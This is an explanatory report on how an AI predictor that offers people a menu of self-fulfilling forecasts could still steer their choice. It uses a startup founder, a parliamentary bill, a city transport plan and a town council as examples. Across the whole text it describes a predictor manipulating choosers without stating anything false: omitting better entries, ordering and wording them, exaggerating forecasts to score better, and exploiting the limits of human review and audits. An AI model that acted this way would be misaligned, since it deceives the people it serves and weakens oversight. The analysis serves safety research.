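# How a predictor can steer human choice through the menu of self-fulfilling outcomes it presents

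## Self-fulfilling forecasts and the proposal to let people choose among them

A self-fulfilling forecast is a prediction that comes true because people hear it and act on it. For example, depositors who hear that a bank is about to fail rush to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it fail. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about such cases in 1948. Economists had worried since the 1920s about the wider problem that publishing a forecast can change what it describes. Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in the subject, because even an AI system that only answers questions (usually called an "oracle") changes the world if enough people trust its answers.

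Self-fulfilling forecasts are awkward when several different forecasts would each come true. In a post about oracles on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rubi and Johannes give the stock market as an example. If a highly trusted oracle forecasts a rise, people buy and prices rise, and if it forecasts a fall, people sell and prices fall. Either forecast would be correct, so the oracle's choice of forecast determines what happens.

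One way to take that power away is to have the predictor list the self-fulfilling forecasts and let people choose among them. In this report, the list is called the menu, and the person or body that picks from it is called the chooser. The predictor might still have much control over the choice, because it could leave forecasts out and it controls their order, wording and level of detail. It may also be impossible for anyone to check that the menu is complete.

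### One founder, three correct forecasts

Imagine a founder who asks a trusted predictor how likely her startup is to succeed. A high number encourages her and a low one discourages her. Write g(p) for the probability that the startup succeeds once the predictor has announced p. This g is the reaction function, and a forecast is self-fulfilling, or a fixed point, when g(p) = p. Suppose that

g(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(αp + β), with α = −25/12 and β = −25/36.

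The long product is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. g rises from 0.05 when the predictor announces 0 to 0.95 when it announces 1.

If the predictor stays silent, the startup succeeds with probability 0.4. The predictor cannot truthfully announce this baseline, because hearing it would lower the founder's chances to 0.31. A predictor that corrects itself would try 0.31 next, find that her chances would then be 0.23, and continue through 0.17 and 0.14 towards 0.1. If it starts at 0.85 instead, the corrections gradually rise to 0.9. A fixed point is stable if repeated re-forecasting from nearby values returns to it, and unstable if it moves away. Close to a fixed point, each round multiplies the remaining error by roughly the slope of g there, so the point is stable if the slope is between 0 and 1 and unstable if it is above 1.

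| Announced forecast | Slope of g | Re-forecasting from nearby | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | returns to 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 1.17 | moves off to 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | returns to 0.9 | 0.09 |

The forecast of 0.8 is still correct, because if the predictor announces it once, the founder succeeds with probability 0.8. Even announcing 0.79 by mistake would be off by only about 0.002. The instability matters when somebody keeps re-forecasting, or uses re-forecasting to search for fixed points, since such a search will almost never land on 0.8.

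Choosing the most accurate of the three forecasts would rule out 0.8 but leave a tie between 0.1 and 0.9. All three are perfectly calibrated. Of many such founders who hear 0.1, one in ten succeeds, and of many who hear 0.9, nine in ten do. A finer measure is the expected squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. At a fixed point this equals p(1 − p), the last column of the table. It is larger for 0.8 than for 0.1 or 0.9, which score exactly the same even though the company probably fails at 0.1 and probably survives at 0.9.

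Some other rule has to break the tie, and the startup's prospects depend on which rule it is. One rule is to start from the baseline and re-forecast until the number settles. Baselines of 0.4 and 0.79 both lead to 0.1, but 0.81 leads to 0.9, so if a founder's baseline is near 0.8, whoever estimates it can flip the result by shifting the estimate two percentage points. Another rule is to prefer the better outcome, but then somebody has to judge which outcome is better. Rubi and Johannes point out that if the oracle does the judging, people must again ask whether its idea of "better" matches theirs, which is the question they had hoped to avoid by building an oracle. Even a fair coin can only choose among the entries somebody put on the list. Each of these rules could therefore be used to steer the outcome, whether or not the predictor has any motive to do so.

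### From election polls to performative prediction

The early writers had a more basic worry, whether a correct public forecast could exist. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the problem to a 1928 thesis by the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Two replies appeared in 1954, one by Grunberg and Modigliani in *The Predictability of Social Events* and one by Herbert Simon, who wrote about election polls.

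Both replies used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology. Palacio-Vera (2023) restates the argument in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If P is the public forecast of a price, R(P) is the price that results, and R is continuous and bounded, then the theorem yields at least one P for which R(P) = P. The proof is short when the forecast is a single probability p and g(p) is the probability that results. Since g(0) cannot be below 0 and g(1) cannot be above 1, a continuous curve between them must meet the diagonal, where g(p) = p.

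The theorem guarantees at least one self-fulfilling forecast but sets no upper limit. Palacio-Vera's model helps to show which questions have several. He divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do (drivers avoiding a traffic jam), and "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do (depositors in a bank run). If hermits dominate, g should fall as p rises, and a falling continuous curve crosses the diagonal exactly once. Trackers tilt the curve upwards, and a rising curve can cross many times. The problem of multiple self-fulfilling forecasts therefore arises mostly where people follow each other or where, like the founder, they do better or worse in line with the forecast they hear.

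Self-fulfilling forecasts are less certain to exist than the 1954 papers suggested. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. There may also be no self-fulfilling forecast if the reaction to forecasts is discontinuous. For example, if an event has probability 0.8 when the forecast is below 0.5, and 0.2 otherwise, no forecast equals the probability it produces.

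Finding a correct P is also difficult in practice because, as Palacio-Vera notes, the forecaster must know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. In 1954 this was a problem for the forecaster. When an AI system does the forecasting, it also makes the system's work hard for other people to check.

The modern treatment began in 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework of performative prediction, which maps each predictor to the data that would arise if somebody deployed it. Within this framework, Perdomo answers the old question favourably by showing that a learner can always efficiently find a randomised predictor whose forecasts match outcomes on average across a collection of tests, however abruptly people react. The mismatch shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observed outcomes. In the jumping example, such a predictor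 could announce 0.5 half the time and slightly less the other half, and the event would then happen half the time.

The same paper shows how little this guarantees. A forecast is "performatively stable" if no rival does better on the data that the forecast itself produces. All three of the founder's fixed points are stable in this sense, including 0.8, so stability here is a weaker condition than resistance to re-forecasting. A forecast is "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest error when each candidate is judged on the data that it would itself produce. Perdomo proves that a predictor can pass every calibration test, and so be stable, while explaining none of the variation in outcomes and doing as badly as the worst of its rivals. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, likewise warns practitioners that retraining a model until it settles may leave it at a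 poor equilibrium.

In the founder example, the announcements with the lowest expected squared error are 0 and 1, at 0.05 each, but both are false because the founder's chances after hearing them are 0.05 and 0.95. Only self-fulfilling forecasts stay true after publication, which is a good reason to restrict a menu to them, but it doesn't determine which one anybody should want.

### Who has proposed a human choice

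Nobody seems to have published a full scheme in which people pick from a list of self-fulfilling forecasts, though researchers have mentioned the idea in passing in other work.

Rubi and Johannes want to remove the choice among self-fulfilling forecasts rather than give it to people. Their ideal oracle ignores the effects of its own answer and treats the rest of the world as fixed, which leaves only one valid forecast. They concede that they do not know how to train an oracle to do this.

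The closest design is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It separates a Predictor, which learns from a fixed dataset and never receives a reward for the effects of its answers, from a Scaffold, the software that decides what to release. The Predictor can estimate g(q), the probability of an event if the system releases the forecast q. The Scaffold then looks for a q that equals g(q). Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that there may be several such values or none.

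When there are several candidate forecasts, the Scaffold selects among them by "explicit, audited criteria", such as a preference for the one with the lower predicted risk of harm. A later summary of the programme describes this step as handed to audited human judgement, which goes further than the requirement. The requirement is only that people can inspect the criteria. It allows a person to look at the candidate forecasts when a question comes in, but doesn't require it. Bengio and colleagues instead reserve for people the decision about what counts as harm.

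Bengio and colleagues also give a small example of why the selection matters. A counter moves one step right or left at each tick, and its probability of moving right equals the released forecast, as long as that forecast lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Every number in that range is therefore self-fulfilling. A predictor could steer the counter to a target by forecasting 3/4 whenever the counter is left of it and 1/4 whenever it is right of it, and every forecast would be correct. They argue that a predictor with the left-right symmetry they ask for could not do this for an off-centre target, although it could still steer the counter towards zero. The example also raises a simpler problem for a menu, because the complete list has infinitely many entries and somebody has to shorten it.

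In a related problem that has had much more attention, an expert forecasts what would follow from each of several actions, and a decision maker then picks one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) credits Othman and Sandholm with posing this problem in 2010 and proving that such forecasts cannot be relied on to lead to the best action. Later authors found ways around this result, each with a drawback. One requires the decision maker to pick at random, with some chance of every action, including terrible ones. Another lets the expert choose the action and pays it in proportion to how well things turn out, so the human no longer chooses. *Joint Scoring Rules* itself makes several predictors compete.

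These results only partly carry over to a menu of forecasts. In the action problem, the decision maker usually knows the options, such as whether or not to build the factory, before consulting anyone. But the founder learns that her options are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 only when the predictor tells her.

### The hand-over in five steps

Any scheme that lets people choose among self-fulfilling forecasts would have to go through the following steps.

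1. Find the fixed points. This needs an estimate of g, which comes from the predictor.
2. Select entries for the menu. Unless somebody else takes this over, the predictor decides whether an unstable forecast such as 0.8 gets a place, and which few numbers stand in for a whole range.
3. Describe the entries and put them in order. The predictor writes the text from which the founder learns what a 0.1 future and a 0.9 future would involve, and one of them comes first.
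4. Let the chooser pick. This is the step that people hold.
5. Announce the pick. People can do this themselves. If the predictor drafts the announcement it holds part of this step as well, because the founder may react to the words as much as to the number.

In the plain version, the predictor still performs the first three steps, all before the chooser sees anything. A chooser who sees only the forecasts 0.1 and 0.8 may well choose 0.8 and never learn that 0.9 was available.

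Designers could reduce the predictor's role by having ordinary code with published rules search for and select the outcomes, much as the Scaffold does for Bengio and colleagues, and having a human editor write the descriptions. It would be harder to avoid relying on the predictor to estimate g. Every entry on the menu is a point where the predictor's estimated curve crosses the diagonal, and in the founder example a small error can remove two of the crossings. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the true curve rises above the diagonal by less than half a percentage point. A predictor that estimated the founder's chances half a point too low everywhere would find only one fixed point, near 0.09, and would present a menu with one entry even if it reported its results honestly. Many real cases would be less sensitive to error, since the two upper fixed points in this example are so close together. A curve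 that rises well above the diagonal keeps its crossings under much larger errors.

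## Why a predictor's menu might be slanted

A menu is slanted if it pushes the chooser towards some self-fulfilling forecasts and away from others for reasons unrelated to what the chooser wants. This could happen because training has given the predictor a goal. It could also happen when the predictor has no goal, because of how its code searches for self-fulfilling forecasts. Preventing the slant requires knowing which cause is at work, since changing the predictor's incentives won't correct a flaw in the search method.

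### Rewards for accuracy

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account of the design by Bengio and colleagues, gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also has to predict the result. He can be fairly sure of being right if he predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly.

A predictor that writes a menu could do something similar by leaving entries out. Suppose its designers reward it for the accuracy of the forecast the chooser picks, measured by squared error. If the chooser picked at random from the founder's three forecasts, the predictor's expected error would be about 0.113. Without 0.8 on the menu, the expected error would fall to 0.09, so training would favour a predictor that leaves 0.8 out.

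Something incidental would then have to break the tie between 0.1 and 0.9. If the upper fixed point were at 0.91, its expected error would be 0.082, and the predictor would score best when the company has good prospects. At 0.89, the error would be 0.098, and the predictor would score best when the company's prospects are poor.

The tie might also break if training led the predictor to take later questions into account. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, assume that a pure predictor is "myopic", meaning that it makes each prediction as good as it can and never chooses an early output to make later predictions easier. A predictor that wasn't myopic might favour 0.1, because once the company had closed there would be no further difficult questions about it.

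A reward for accuracy can even favour false forecasts, such as 0 and 1 in the founder's case. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters whose forecasts cannot affect the outcome expect their best average score from reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if they expect any other report to score worse. Squared error is strictly proper. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) found in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that honest reporting usually stops being the best policy when the forecast does affect the outcome.

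Suppose, for example, that a bill in parliament passes with probability 0.3 + 0.5p after the predictor announces a probability p that it will pass. The only self-fulfilling forecast is 0.6, and its expected squared error is 0.24. If the predictor instead announces that the bill is certain to pass, it passes with probability 0.8, so the forecast is off by twenty percentage points but gets a better score, with an expected squared error of 0.2.

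This happens because a small exaggeration barely lowers the predictor's score. The penalty grows with the square of the misreport, while the benefit of making the outcome more predictable grows in proportion to the misreport. Under squared error, the benefit at a fixed point disappears only if the forecast is exactly 0.5 or small changes to it don't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem for some reaction functions, including some with only one fixed point. They also prove that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth and spread-out distribution, and the scoring rule is smooth too, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

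How much the predictor exaggerates depends on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. For squared-error scoring with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the gap between the report and the true probability is at most the steepest slope of the reaction function times the report's distance from one half. If the bill passed with probability 0.45 + 0.25p, the best report would be 0.65 and the true probability about 0.61, a much smaller error.

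They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using 1,000 random linear reaction functions, and 948 of the runs produced an answer within the time limit. The distance between the best-scoring report and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the runs, the distance was above 0.138. Random linear functions do not describe any real audience, so these figures are a poor guide to the errors a deployed predictor would make.

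A designer could look for a better scoring rule. For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the best report as close to honest as the designer likes, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules penalize some errors enormously more than others. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. For three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper scoring rule can give this guarantee.

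Even the two-outcome rules give some fixed points a better expected score than others. Under any strictly proper rule, the fixed point with the best expected score is either the highest or the lowest. Under the rules that Oesterheld and colleagues construct, it is the one that gives the highest probability to whichever outcome the designers list first. The predictor therefore does best when the founder hears 0.9 if "success" is listed first, and 0.1 if "failure" is. The designers might choose the order without realising that it affects which prediction scores best.

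This can slant a menu only if the designers score the predictor on outcomes that its own outputs have influenced, and the predictor can learn about that influence. Alignment Forum users debated the second condition in October 2019, after Abram Demski published a short story about a prediction machine called Predict-O-Matic. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, because it would have no special knowledge of itself and could not know its prediction before it had finished making it. Lukas Finnveden replied in the comments that if the machine's predictions affect the future during training, versions that find fixed points will make fewer mistakes, and training will select them. He agreed that a machine would probably not behave this way if it learned only from data it could not affect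 and its designers then froze it.

John_Maxwell's argument is weaker for menus. To list the self-fulfilling forecasts, somebody has to ask the predictor what would happen after each possible announcement, and it can answer without working out that the announcement is its own.

### Searching from the baseline

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest re-forecasting to remove the incentive to exaggerate, since in each round the predictor treats the probability that its last forecast produced as fixed. They argue that this could be safer than maximising the score, because the predictor does not choose the fixed point to serve a goal, and the one it reaches depends on accidents such as where the process starts. What happens to the founder still depends on those accidents.

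The founder example comes from *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026). A search that starts from the founder's baseline of 0.4 and keeps re-forecasting comes within one percentage point of 0.1 after six rounds. The forecast can only move down from that baseline, because g(p) is below p everywhere between 0.1 and 0.8.

The resulting menu has one entry, in which the founder probably fails. The predictor was honest about g at every step and had nothing to gain from her failure.

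Heitzig wants a rule that leaves the oracle nothing to choose, and defends leaving out the higher fixed points by arguing that a person who starts honestly from the baseline would never reach them. That defence is reasonable if the aim is to produce one answer without favouritism. It fails for a menu, which is meant to show people futures they would not have reached anyway.

Starting the search from random points helps a little. Four fifths of the starting points lead to 0.1 and one fifth lead to 0.9. Ten random starts would therefore miss 0.9 about 11% of the time, and would almost certainly miss 0.8.

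With the same honest predictor and the same founder, another ordinary search method can offer mostly success instead of only failure. Suppose the code tries every forecast from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and keeps those within half a percentage point of the probability they produce. It would keep only 0.10 at the low end, but everything from 0.78 to 0.91 at the high end, because g(p) stays so close to p there. The company would probably succeed under fourteen of the fifteen forecasts on the menu, and a chooser who picked at random would nearly always pick one of those.

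In the 2019 discussion, Demski said that a system which deliberately looks for fixed points has explicit "handles" for steering the world, since something has to select among them, even if at random. A system that doesn't look for them lacks those handles, but it may still drift to a fixed point or keep giving inconsistent answers forever. He gave the example of a person who often asks Predict-O-Matic what they will do and then often does it. The predictions make the person's behaviour a little more regular, the machine learns the more regular pattern, and its new predictions make the person more regular still. Together they reach a fixed point without either searching for one. Demski added that if the machine can predict some of this process, it may "jump ahead" and predict something closer to the end result straight away.

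Predictors without self-knowledge can also drift this way. A follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes two such predictors that receive each other's predictions and move towards fixed points together.

This drift could also affect a search that starts from the baseline. The baseline is what people would do without a new forecast, and earlier forecasts may have changed that. If founders have heard low numbers for years, their chances without a new forecast may be lower than they used to be, and the search would then start even further from 0.9.

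### Approval by people who see only the forecast

Having people review the candidate forecasts and reject the bad ones is a limited safeguard, because they can judge a future only by the information in its forecast.

Hubinger and colleagues describe this problem for a predictor that has learned to forecast what cameras will show. If people always took the action that the predictor said would lead to the most happy humans, they could easily end up in a world where humans only look happy on camera. This argument is about plans of action, but it also applies to self-fulfilling forecasts, because announcing an entry from the menu is an action too. The chooser knows the consequences of announcing an entry only through the forecast, so an entry can pass the check by looking good there, even if its actual consequences are bad.

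This is a small problem for the founder, who sees three numbers and can easily tell them apart. It is more serious when the forecast is a long text. A city might ask what its transport system will look like in ten years, and there could be a great many descriptions, each of which would come true if the city published it and planned around it.

Suppose there are 100 such descriptions, and only five describe futures that the residents would be glad of once they lived in them. A careful reviewer approves nine out of ten of the good ones and one out of ten of the others. She would approve four or five good futures and nine or ten bad ones, so about two thirds of the menu would be bad. These numbers are invented, but whenever good futures are rare enough and reviewers sometimes approve bad ones, most of the menu will be bad even if the predictor deceives no one.

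The problem gets worse if the designers also train the predictor on the reviewers' verdicts. Training would then reward whatever makes a description pass, whether or not the future it describes is good. Bengio and colleagues make a related complaint that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings rewards outputs for their effect on the people who judge them. LawZero blames this kind of training for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear.

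### Forecasting which entry people will pick

A predictor that knows enough about people can also forecast which entry they will choose. If that forecast affects the menu, it may help cause the choice it predicts.

A town council might ask a predictor where new shops will open. Developers follow the published forecast, so "mostly in the north" and "mostly in the south" would both come true. The software that shows the council these two options puts the one the predictor expects it to pick at the top, much as a search engine might. Suppose the council picks the top entry 60% of the time. If the predictor forecasts that the council will pick the north, the north goes on top and the council probably picks it. The same is true of the south. Both forecasts of the council's choice are therefore self-fulfilling, and the predictor is again choosing between them, although the council has the final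 say.

Shortening a long menu can have the same effect. If the software drops entries that it expects few people to pick, nobody can pick them, and the records seem to confirm that nobody was interested. To produce this effect, the software needs only a forecast of people's choices and a rule that uses the forecast to arrange the menu.

The effect would be stronger if the designers rewarded the predictor for forecasting the pick accurately. It would then score best with menus on which the pick is easy to foresee, ideally with a single attractive entry and several dreadful ones.

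### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues try to prevent the predictor from acquiring goals of this sort through what they call consequence-invariant training. The designers train the Predictor on a fixed dataset, and they may not reward, penalise, rank or select versions of it because of what happens, or what they would like to happen, after they deploy it. This also rules out less obvious kinds of feedback, such as releasing several versions and keeping whichever proves most accurate. In the World Cup example, consequence-invariant training would be like judging the footballer's forecasts only on matches that ended before he joined the team.

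The Predictor can still estimate how people would react to each forecast, because the system treats the announcement as something imposed from outside.

This rule directly addresses rewards for accuracy. If nobody scores the Predictor on what happens after the founder hears its forecast, training gives it no reason to drop 0.8 or to exaggerate the bill's chances. The rule also closely matches the condition under which Finnveden expected a predictor not to seek fixed points. The preference could return through the Scaffold if its written criteria required it to keep the forecasts with the lowest expected error, but an auditor could then read that criterion and object to it.

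Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that the probability of this is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group with about the same training error, multiplied by the factor by which training could raise that share. They argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would take either very large errors or many errors that fit together, and that the factor is small because nothing in training favours harmful predictors. They support both claims with plausibility arguments and do not measure either number in a real system.

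The result is more reassuring about a slant shared by many menus than about a slant in one. To tilt thousands of menus towards the same end, a predictor would need to make many errors that fit together, which is the kind of failure the proof addresses. But a single error of half a percentage point is enough to remove 0.8 and 0.9 from the founder's menu. Bengio and colleagues say their argument does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

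Consequence-invariant training does not solve the problem of searching for fixed points, which happens in the Scaffold after training and can go wrong even if the Predictor's answers are perfect. An auditor who checked only the Scaffold's criteria for selecting among fixed points would miss this problem. If the search starts at 0.4 and finds only 0.1, the criteria make no difference because there is only one fixed point to select. The audit would also have to cover where the search starts, how many times it runs and how close a forecast must be to count as self-fulfilling.

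The design helps only partly with human approval. The rule forbids the designers to train the Predictor on reviewers' verdicts about its answers. The design also separates "somebody claimed that x" from "x is true" in the training data, so that people can ask whether residents will be well off, as well as what residents will say. If this worked, it would help with the camera problem, but Bengio and colleagues concede that they have only partly solved the problem of extracting a model's knowledge. The rule also doesn't cover reviewers who screen a menu after training and before release, and they would still let through nine or ten bad transport plans for every four or five good ones. Letting the Scaffold choose the candidate with the lowest predicted harm has a similar weakness, because it favours futures whose harm the Predictor has underestimated.

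The town council is also only partly protected. The Predictor gains nothing when its forecast of the council's choice comes true, so it has no incentive to make it come true. But if the Scaffold puts the likelier pick at the top, the forecast still influences where the shops open. The designers could avoid this by sorting entries in a fixed order, such as alphabetically, and never letting forecasts of the pick affect the layout. A fixed order may favour whichever entry comes first, but the Predictor would no longer control which one that is.

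Earlier menus can also affect later ones more slowly, through training data. Bengio and colleagues allow designers to record what happened after deployment and add it to the dataset for a later training run. This does not reward anyone, but the next Predictor then learns from outcomes that the last one influenced. If the old menus offered founders only a forecast of 0.1, the new data would contain many discouraged founders and hardly any who had heard 0.9, so the new Predictor would have little evidence about what a high forecast does. The loop that Demski described between a person and a machine could then continue from one training run to the next. Designers could slow it down by giving some founders no forecast, which would at least keep a fresh record of the baseline.

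## What the predictor can bring about without a false statement

How far a slanted menu can move the outcome depends on the rules for menus. Suppose the rules forbid lying, so every forecast on the menu is self-fulfilling. Suppose also that the chooser is very hard to manipulate. She ranks all possible outcomes in a fixed order with no ties, reads the whole menu and always picks the entry she ranks highest. The predictor knows her ranking and can only leave entries out.

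### Leaving out the better entries

If a menu may have a single entry, the predictor can obtain any outcome by listing it alone. Designers might therefore require at least k entries. The predictor can then get the chooser to pick an outcome by listing it with at least k − 1 outcomes that she likes less. This works for every outcome except the k − 1 that she likes least, since those have too few outcomes ranked below them.

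Suppose she ranks five outcomes from A (best) to E (worst), and the menu must have at least three entries. She chooses C from {C, D, E}, B from {B, D, E}, and A from any menu that includes it. The predictor cannot bring about D, because only E is worse and the third entry would have to be something she prefers to D.

If the predictor presents {C, D, E}, it makes no false statement and the chooser picks freely from three options, but she ends up with her third choice out of five. To obtain C, the predictor only has to know that she ranks D and E below it, and very bad outcomes are usually easy to identify.

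Requiring a minimum menu length barely limits the predictor when there are many self-fulfilling forecasts. In the city with 100 possible descriptions of its future transport system, five of them good, a predictor that must list ten can still obtain any of the top 91. The menu would need 96 entries to guarantee the residents one of the five good futures.

The result would be much better if ordinary code drew ten of the 100 descriptions at random. The best of the ten would rank about ninth on average, and the menu would have a 42% chance of including at least one of the five good futures. The residents do worse with a short menu in either case, but most of the danger comes from letting the predictor choose what goes on it.

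### Offering the baseline as well

Designers could also let the chooser turn down every forecast and keep the baseline. If she ranks the baseline between C and D, she will never pick D or E, however short the menu is.

| Fewest forecasts on the menu | Worst outcome the predictor can obtain | Worst outcome if she can also pick the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | baseline |
| 2 | D | baseline |
| 3 | C | C |
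| 4 | B | B |
| 5 | A | A |

If the predictor must list at least three forecasts, the baseline rules out nothing more in this example, because the length rule already excludes D and E. The baseline matters more when there are many bad outcomes. A predictor that must list three forecasts out of twenty can bring about any of the chooser's top eighteen outcomes, but if she can keep the baseline, it cannot bring about any outcome she ranks below the baseline.

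The founder benefits in the same way. If the predictor lists only 0.1, she can refuse it and keep her baseline of 0.4. This assumes that refusing restores the baseline, which is doubtful if she has already read the menu.

Offering the baseline does not help the chooser get anything better than C. To get her a better outcome, designers could require the menu to include at least two forecasts that she ranks above the baseline. The worst such menu is {B, C}, which yields B. But some questions have fewer than two such forecasts, so designers would have to exempt them, and somebody would have to check the predictor's claim that a question qualified for the exemption.

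Political scientists call this kind of power agenda setting. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and puts a single proposal to a referendum. If the voters reject it, they get a fallback budget, usually set by law. The official knows what the voters want, just as the predictor knows the chooser's ranking.

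Romer and Rosenthal found that the official gains power as the fall-back gets worse. Suppose every voter wants a budget of $10 million and dislikes a budget more the further it is from that figure in either direction. If rejection means a budget of $8 million, the official can get $12 million. If it means $4 million, the official can get $16 million, and if it means no school, $20 million. (They assume that indifferent voters say yes.) If the fall-back is $10 million or more, no budget larger than the fall-back can pass.

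Most voters may therefore be better off if the official can impose some tax without their approval. If every dollar needs approval, the fall-back is zero, and the official can use the threat of zero to get an excessive budget through. Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the model in Oregon, where school boards needed a referendum only for budgets above a legal limit. The limit depended on what each district had spent in 1916, increased by 6% a year, so it varied widely between districts for reasons unrelated to their current spending.

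The right to refuse a menu protects people only from outcomes worse than they would get without a forecast. A founder who would have a 5% chance of success without a forecast would accept a menu that offered only a 10% chance.

The school official cannot change the legal fall-back, but a predictor's earlier forecasts may have lowered the baseline. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) also considers how an official could exploit a series of elections, a situation closer to that of a predictor that people consult repeatedly.

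Voters also know about budgets that are not on the ballot, so they can complain about the proposal or elect a different school board, while someone choosing from the predictor's menu may know only the outcomes on it.

### When the chooser is a council

A council may not have a single ranking of the outcomes, even if each of its members does. The order of the votes can then decide the result, even when the menu is complete.

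Suppose a predictor can forecast that new shops will open in the north, the south or the centre, and whichever forecast it publishes will come true. One of three councillors ranks these outcomes north, south, centre. The second ranks them south, centre, north, and the third ranks them centre, north, south. Two of the three prefer north to south, two prefer south to centre, and two prefer centre to north.

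If the council votes on two options at a time and drops the loser, the option that enters last always wins. For example, north beats south but then loses to centre, and if south and centre go first, south wins but then loses to north. The predictor could therefore obtain any of the three outcomes by setting the order of the votes, without hiding anything, as long as the councillors vote for the option they prefer in each round.

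*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) suggests that the agenda alone can be used to control a group's decision in some circumstances, though nobody yet knew how wide a range. Councils can protect themselves fairly easily by setting the order of votes or drawing lots for it.

### Reading silence as bad news

So far the chooser has accepted the menu without asking why the predictor left some outcomes out. Economists have shown that, under certain conditions, suspicion about such omissions is enough to force full disclosure.

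*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) study sellers who may stay silent but may not lie. Suppose each product has a quality from 1 to 10, which its seller can prove. The seller of a 10 will prove it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 9, so the seller of a 9 gains by proving that. The same reasoning continues down the scale until only the seller of a 1 has nothing to gain from speaking. Buyers are therefore right to assume that a silent seller has the worst product, and sellers cannot profit from hiding their quality.

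Milgrom's buyers also read vague claims sceptically. If a salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, they might conclude that the product doesn't exceed it by much. A city could read its transport forecasts the same way. If a forecast is for journey times to fall "by at least 5%", the city should plan for a 5% fall.

This reasoning works better for the description of an entry than for the list of entries. A predictor describing an entry it favours is in much the same position as the seller. If the description leaves out fares, the city can assume they will be terrible, so the predictor does better to report them unless they really will be terrible.

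A missing entry is different because the chooser's suspicion may not give the predictor a reason to reveal it. Suppose the chooser sees {C, D, E}, suspects that better outcomes are missing and refuses to pick anything. She gets the baseline, which she likes less than C. The threat of refusal makes the predictor reveal A only if the baseline is worse for its goal than A. If C is best for its goal, the baseline second best and A worst, hiding A is still the best policy. The seller is never in this position, because a lower opinion of the product always means fewer sales.

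Sceptical buyers also need to know that there was something to disclose. Milgrom's model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests a variant in which the number of facts is random and cannot be verified, but leaves it for others. For a menu, the equivalent statement is that it lists every self-fulfilling forecast. This is much harder to check than whether a listed forecast is self-fulfilling.

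Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. One of his explanations is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so managers with bad news can pass as managers with no news.

Suppose, for example, that quality is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and a quarter of sellers don't know their product's quality and can't prove their ignorance. Buyers can then no longer treat silence as proof of the lowest quality. In equilibrium, they value a silent seller's product at about 33, and every informed seller with a worse product stays silent. Half of the silent sellers are then hiding their product's quality, and buyers know this but can't tell which half. Even if only one seller in a hundred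 were uninformed, sellers with the worst 9% of products could stay silent.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar seller whose product tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces high quality but says nothing about low quality, so buyers can't tell bad results from inconclusive ones. In the paper's general model, the sender always withholds some information.

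A predictor's silence is even easier to excuse, because often there is nothing to add. Suppose one question in five has an outcome better than those on the menu, and the predictor always hides it. After the chooser sees the menu, the chance that a better outcome exists is only 20%, the same as before she looked. If she always assumed that the predictor was hiding one, she would be wrong about four menus in five. If ordering another search cost her more than a fifth of what a better outcome would be worth, she would do better to accept the menu, even knowing that the predictor hides every better outcome it finds.

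### Choosing which facts to report

The chooser could reject D and E because she could see that they were worse than the baseline of doing nothing. If the predictor also decides how much to reveal about each entry, she may accept outcomes she would refuse if she knew more.

Some selection is unavoidable, since people cannot read everything. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k facts about a product. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one he reports. This stops her from being too optimistic on average, but she doesn't learn much. If a predictor reports the ten most favourable facts out of a thousand about some future, a sceptical reader learns only that the other 990 are no better than the worst of those ten.

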